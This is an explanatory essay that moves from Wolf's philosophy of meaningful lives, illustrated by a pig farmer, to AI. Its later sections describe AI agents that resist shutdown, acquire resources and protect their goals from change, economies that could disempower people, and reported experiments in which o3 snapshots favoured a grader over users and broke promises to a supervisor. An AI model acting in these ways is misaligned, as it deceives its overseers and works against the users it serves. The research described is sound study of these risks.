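The claim that the farmer's passion is misplaced invites the question "Who's to say?" Wolf asks it herself and answers, "No one in particular". She claims no special authority for philosophers. People form their first ideas about what is worthwhile in childhood and improve them by comparing experiences and having to defend their views. Wolf thinks they should hold these views tentatively, and that the purpose of thinking about meaning isn't to rank people's lives.

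Wolf concedes that her examples reflect bourgeois American values, but Haidt thinks they reflect the even narrower values of politically liberal bourgeois Americans. The farmer example is more open to this complaint than the Sisyphus example because pig farming is a real occupation, one that most academic philosophers presumably know only from outside. Parmer raises the related suspicion that when we judge one life more meaningful than another, we may only be reporting which would mean more to us, given what we already care about.

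Haidt would replace objective worth with "vital engagement", an absorbing interest that has grown into a web of knowledge, activities and relationships. His example is a student who loved riding. When he asked, she could name horses from earlier centuries, and most of her close friends were "horse friends", which he took as signs of vital engagement. Arpaly appeals to ordinary needs for company, learning and pride in a skill. She describes a child with an intellectual disability who works hard to learn to keep goldfish. The fish bring him visitors and a sense of achievement, which she thinks is enough to explain why they give his life meaning.

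These ideas account well for Sisyphus, whose work is solitary and teaches him almost nothing. What they imply about the farmer depends on facts the example leaves out, such as whether he has friends among the other breeders or is still getting better at his job. If both are true, his life may count as meaningful by these standards, even if all he wants is more land.

Wolf replies that it isn't obvious why satisfying one's nature should make a life meaningful, since a person's nature might as easily be belligerent as peaceable. Buying field after field would perfectly suit a farmer who was acquisitive by nature, but we could still ask whether it was worth doing.

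Wolf doesn't think it would hurt Haidt's student to ask this about her riding, just as analytic philosophers ask it about their books. Even if the answer disappointed her, she wouldn't have to give up horses, because pleasure is a good enough reason to ride and most people have several sources of meaning. The farmer would have more to lose by asking, because he has nothing besides the farm, at least as the example describes him.

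## Artificial agents and economies that pursue means without ends

The pig farmer doesn't seem to appear in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). But several writers on AI describe agents that gather resources without limit, or economies that grow without serving anyone. Both resemble the farm in structure, economies more closely than single agents, though neither Wolf nor Wiggins drew the parallel.

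### Why almost any agent would want land

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a machine built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took precautions. Nobody would have to program these behaviors into it, because the machine can't win games once it is off, and more computing power would help it win more.

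The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group summary of part of his later book, gives the examples of staying alive and controlling money. Land is another example, since a farmer, a monastery and a solar power company could all use the same field. We therefore learn little about someone's final goal by watching him buy field after field. The thesis has exceptions. A machine whose only goal is to finish a crossword by noon has little use for land or for surviving past noon.

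Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an AI system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. For years it might look just like the farmer, buying mines to get steel to build machines to dig more mines. But it does all this to make paperclips, so if we asked Hume's question about why it wants the steel, we would soon reach something it wants for its own sake.

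Most people would consider a universe full of paperclips nearly worthless. So the maximizer's failing is that it pursues the wrong goal. It resembles Sisyphus Fulfilled in getting what it aims for, but it may not be fulfilled, since Bostrom's argument doesn't require the machine to feel anything.

Bostrom expects an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips to protect that goal from change, because a future self that had stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them. People guard their goals less carefully, which is how, in Mill's account, some come to want money for itself. An ideally rational maximizer might therefore be less likely than a person to start valuing the means for their own sake.

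### Firms that sell only to one another

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he labels as speculation, comes much closer to the pig farm. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve human life, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

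Alexander then removes these people one at a time. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a program replaces the chief executive, each time to increase profit. An automated investment fund takes over the shares. Finally the company makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials from place to place. If this happens everywhere, the result is an economy that Alexander calls "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". Automated firms dig mines, build roads and sell one another robots, and the economy shows the usual signs of growth.

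His smallest version has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. They could go on trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted either product. The cycle is like the pig farmer's, with two steps instead of three, and corresponds to the case in which nobody ever eats the pigs.

The economy as a whole resembles the pig farmer, but the individual companies do not. Each of Alexander's companies aims to make money, and a program that pursues profit for its own sake has a final goal, just as the paperclip maximizer does. The loop appears only when we ask what all the companies together are for. An economy also has no life that could be more or less meaningful, at least in Wolf's sense, so calling it pointless means that it produces nothing worth having.

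Alexander raises the main objection himself. The earliest companies had to sell to people, later ones could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every company should trace back to some human demand. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop, because nobody demands one. He also suspects, less confidently, that every chain of investment funds must end with human owners. A commenter named Graeme adds that even if automation made nearly everyone obsolete, a few million very rich people would still want things.

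The remaining possibility is that the purpose gets lost by accident. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the errors could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer preserves 99 percent of the purpose it receives. About 37 percent of the original purpose would remain after the hundredth layer, and if each layer preserved only 95 percent, less than 1 percent would remain. Real errors needn't compound so neatly, because some cancel out and dissatisfied customers take their business elsewhere.

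Alexander gives two real examples. Investors were considering floating platforms halfway between New York and London, to profit from the time signals take to cross the ocean, and he isn't sure whose needs those would serve. Two pricing algorithms once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million by reacting to each other. Neither example is close to a self-sustaining economy, and Alexander doesn't expect one, because he thinks a superintelligent system would probably disrupt everything first.

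### How people could lose their place as customers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that requires no accident. They argue that economies serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product, and payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because someone needs their work. AI could undo this in several steps:

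1. AI systems do more and more mental work better and more cheaply than people, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't.
2. Firms and workers see this coming and invest less in human skills, which speeds up the change.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and household spending shrinks with them unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.
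4. AI systems also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and steer what consumers buy, so human preferences shape the economy less.

Rising wages wouldn't refute this account. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. *the economics of transformative ai*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes the same pattern and concludes that the economy doesn't need us.

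Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may stay rich while nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all say in economic decisions to cattle on an industrial farm, a position that would correspond to that of the pigs in Wolf's example.

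Relative disempowerment needn't make an economy pointless. Suppose output grows by 10 percent a year, while the share that people consume starts at 70 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year. After fifty years people consume only about 5 percent of output, but about nine times as much as at the start. Unlike the pig farmer, this economy still produces for something other than further production. If the share fell by 10 percent of its value each year instead, consumption would shrink by 1 percent a year, and the economy would approach a closed loop without quite becoming one.

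*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because firms that sell to households would lose customers as wages fell, and voters would presumably demand help. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate these objections, arguing that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether governments act while they still need their citizens' work and taxes.

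### Harm and emptiness

An automated economy could hurt people by taking what they need, and it could also fail to produce anything worth having. Either problem can occur without the other. The steel and robot companies would harm no one if they operated on a lifeless planet that nobody could reach, but they would still achieve nothing. If an AI system seized the world's farmland to power brilliant research in mathematics, people would starve, even though the research might be valuable.

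Alexander imagines governments and charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. This would reconnect production to people who can enjoy it, but it wouldn't stop a company from paving over the Amazon for profit or guarantee that the gains went to anything important. He suggests that with so much output and only a few billion people, firms might end up delivering glacier water from Pluto.

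Alexander also considers a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to fund mathematical research. If the charity controlled a tenth of a percent of the economy, it would do little to crowd people out and would give some production a purpose beyond more production. Anyone who thinks mathematics has final value should count the research as an end outside the loop, even though no human consumer asks for the results.

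Kulveit and colleagues say that an economy devoted to aims irrelevant to people would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life fell. On that view, the emptiness of such an economy is itself a harm, because people could have used the same energy and materials for things they care about.

### Whether means can turn into final goals

The British philosopher Nick Land, whom Alexander names as a loose inspiration for his essay, rejects the orthogonality thesis in his blog post "Against Orthogonality". He argues that drives like those on Omohundro's list are the only real purposes there are, and that every final goal nature has produced is an overgrown instrumental one. He adds that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one devoted to anything else. If he is right, competition favors minds like that of the farmer who loves acreage for its own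 sake.

This has some merit as history. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the pleasure of eating and the warmth of social bonds help people survive. But people now want their friends' company for its own sake. The fact that it began as a means to survival doesn't show that it is worth less, or that survival is what people really want.

Land's claim about competition is harder to assess. A paperclip maximizer that understood compound growth would improve itself before making paperclips, much as the farmer who plans one big feast lets his herd multiply first. While it waited, it could compete as well as a mind that wanted only growth. But if the competition never eased, it might never make any paperclips.

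Some recent experiments bear on a more modest version of the idea. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For developers, the score is a means of getting useful work. A model might come to pursue the score instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to help the user and one that wants a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

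The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, avoided this problem by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy adopted the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference above the users'. The preferences needed to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

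They applied this test to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

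| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training.

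Even in o3, the results don't show that a means has become a final goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for itself and models that want it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. To tell these apart, it would help to apply Aristotle's test and ask whether the model would still seek approval if nothing came of it. A model that wants approval only as protection has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect it. Either way, the model isn't in a loop of means, since its reasons end at approval or at whatever approval protects.

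Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only on that kind. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that could do equally well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

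A trait can also spread without earning any reward. In the theoretical setup of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended on an answer's quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, but it couldn't spread if no answer had it at the start. The results closely matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that links changes in a trait to its correlation with success.

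A love of land could spread among farmers in the same way, if those who had it also happened to be better at raising pigs. But knowing how common a trait is doesn't tell us whether a farmer loves land or buys it out of prudence. The hypothesis about varied training has the same limit, because it is about how often models will seek reward and would hold whether they wanted reward for itself or for something else. It therefore doesn't describe a system caught in a loop of means.
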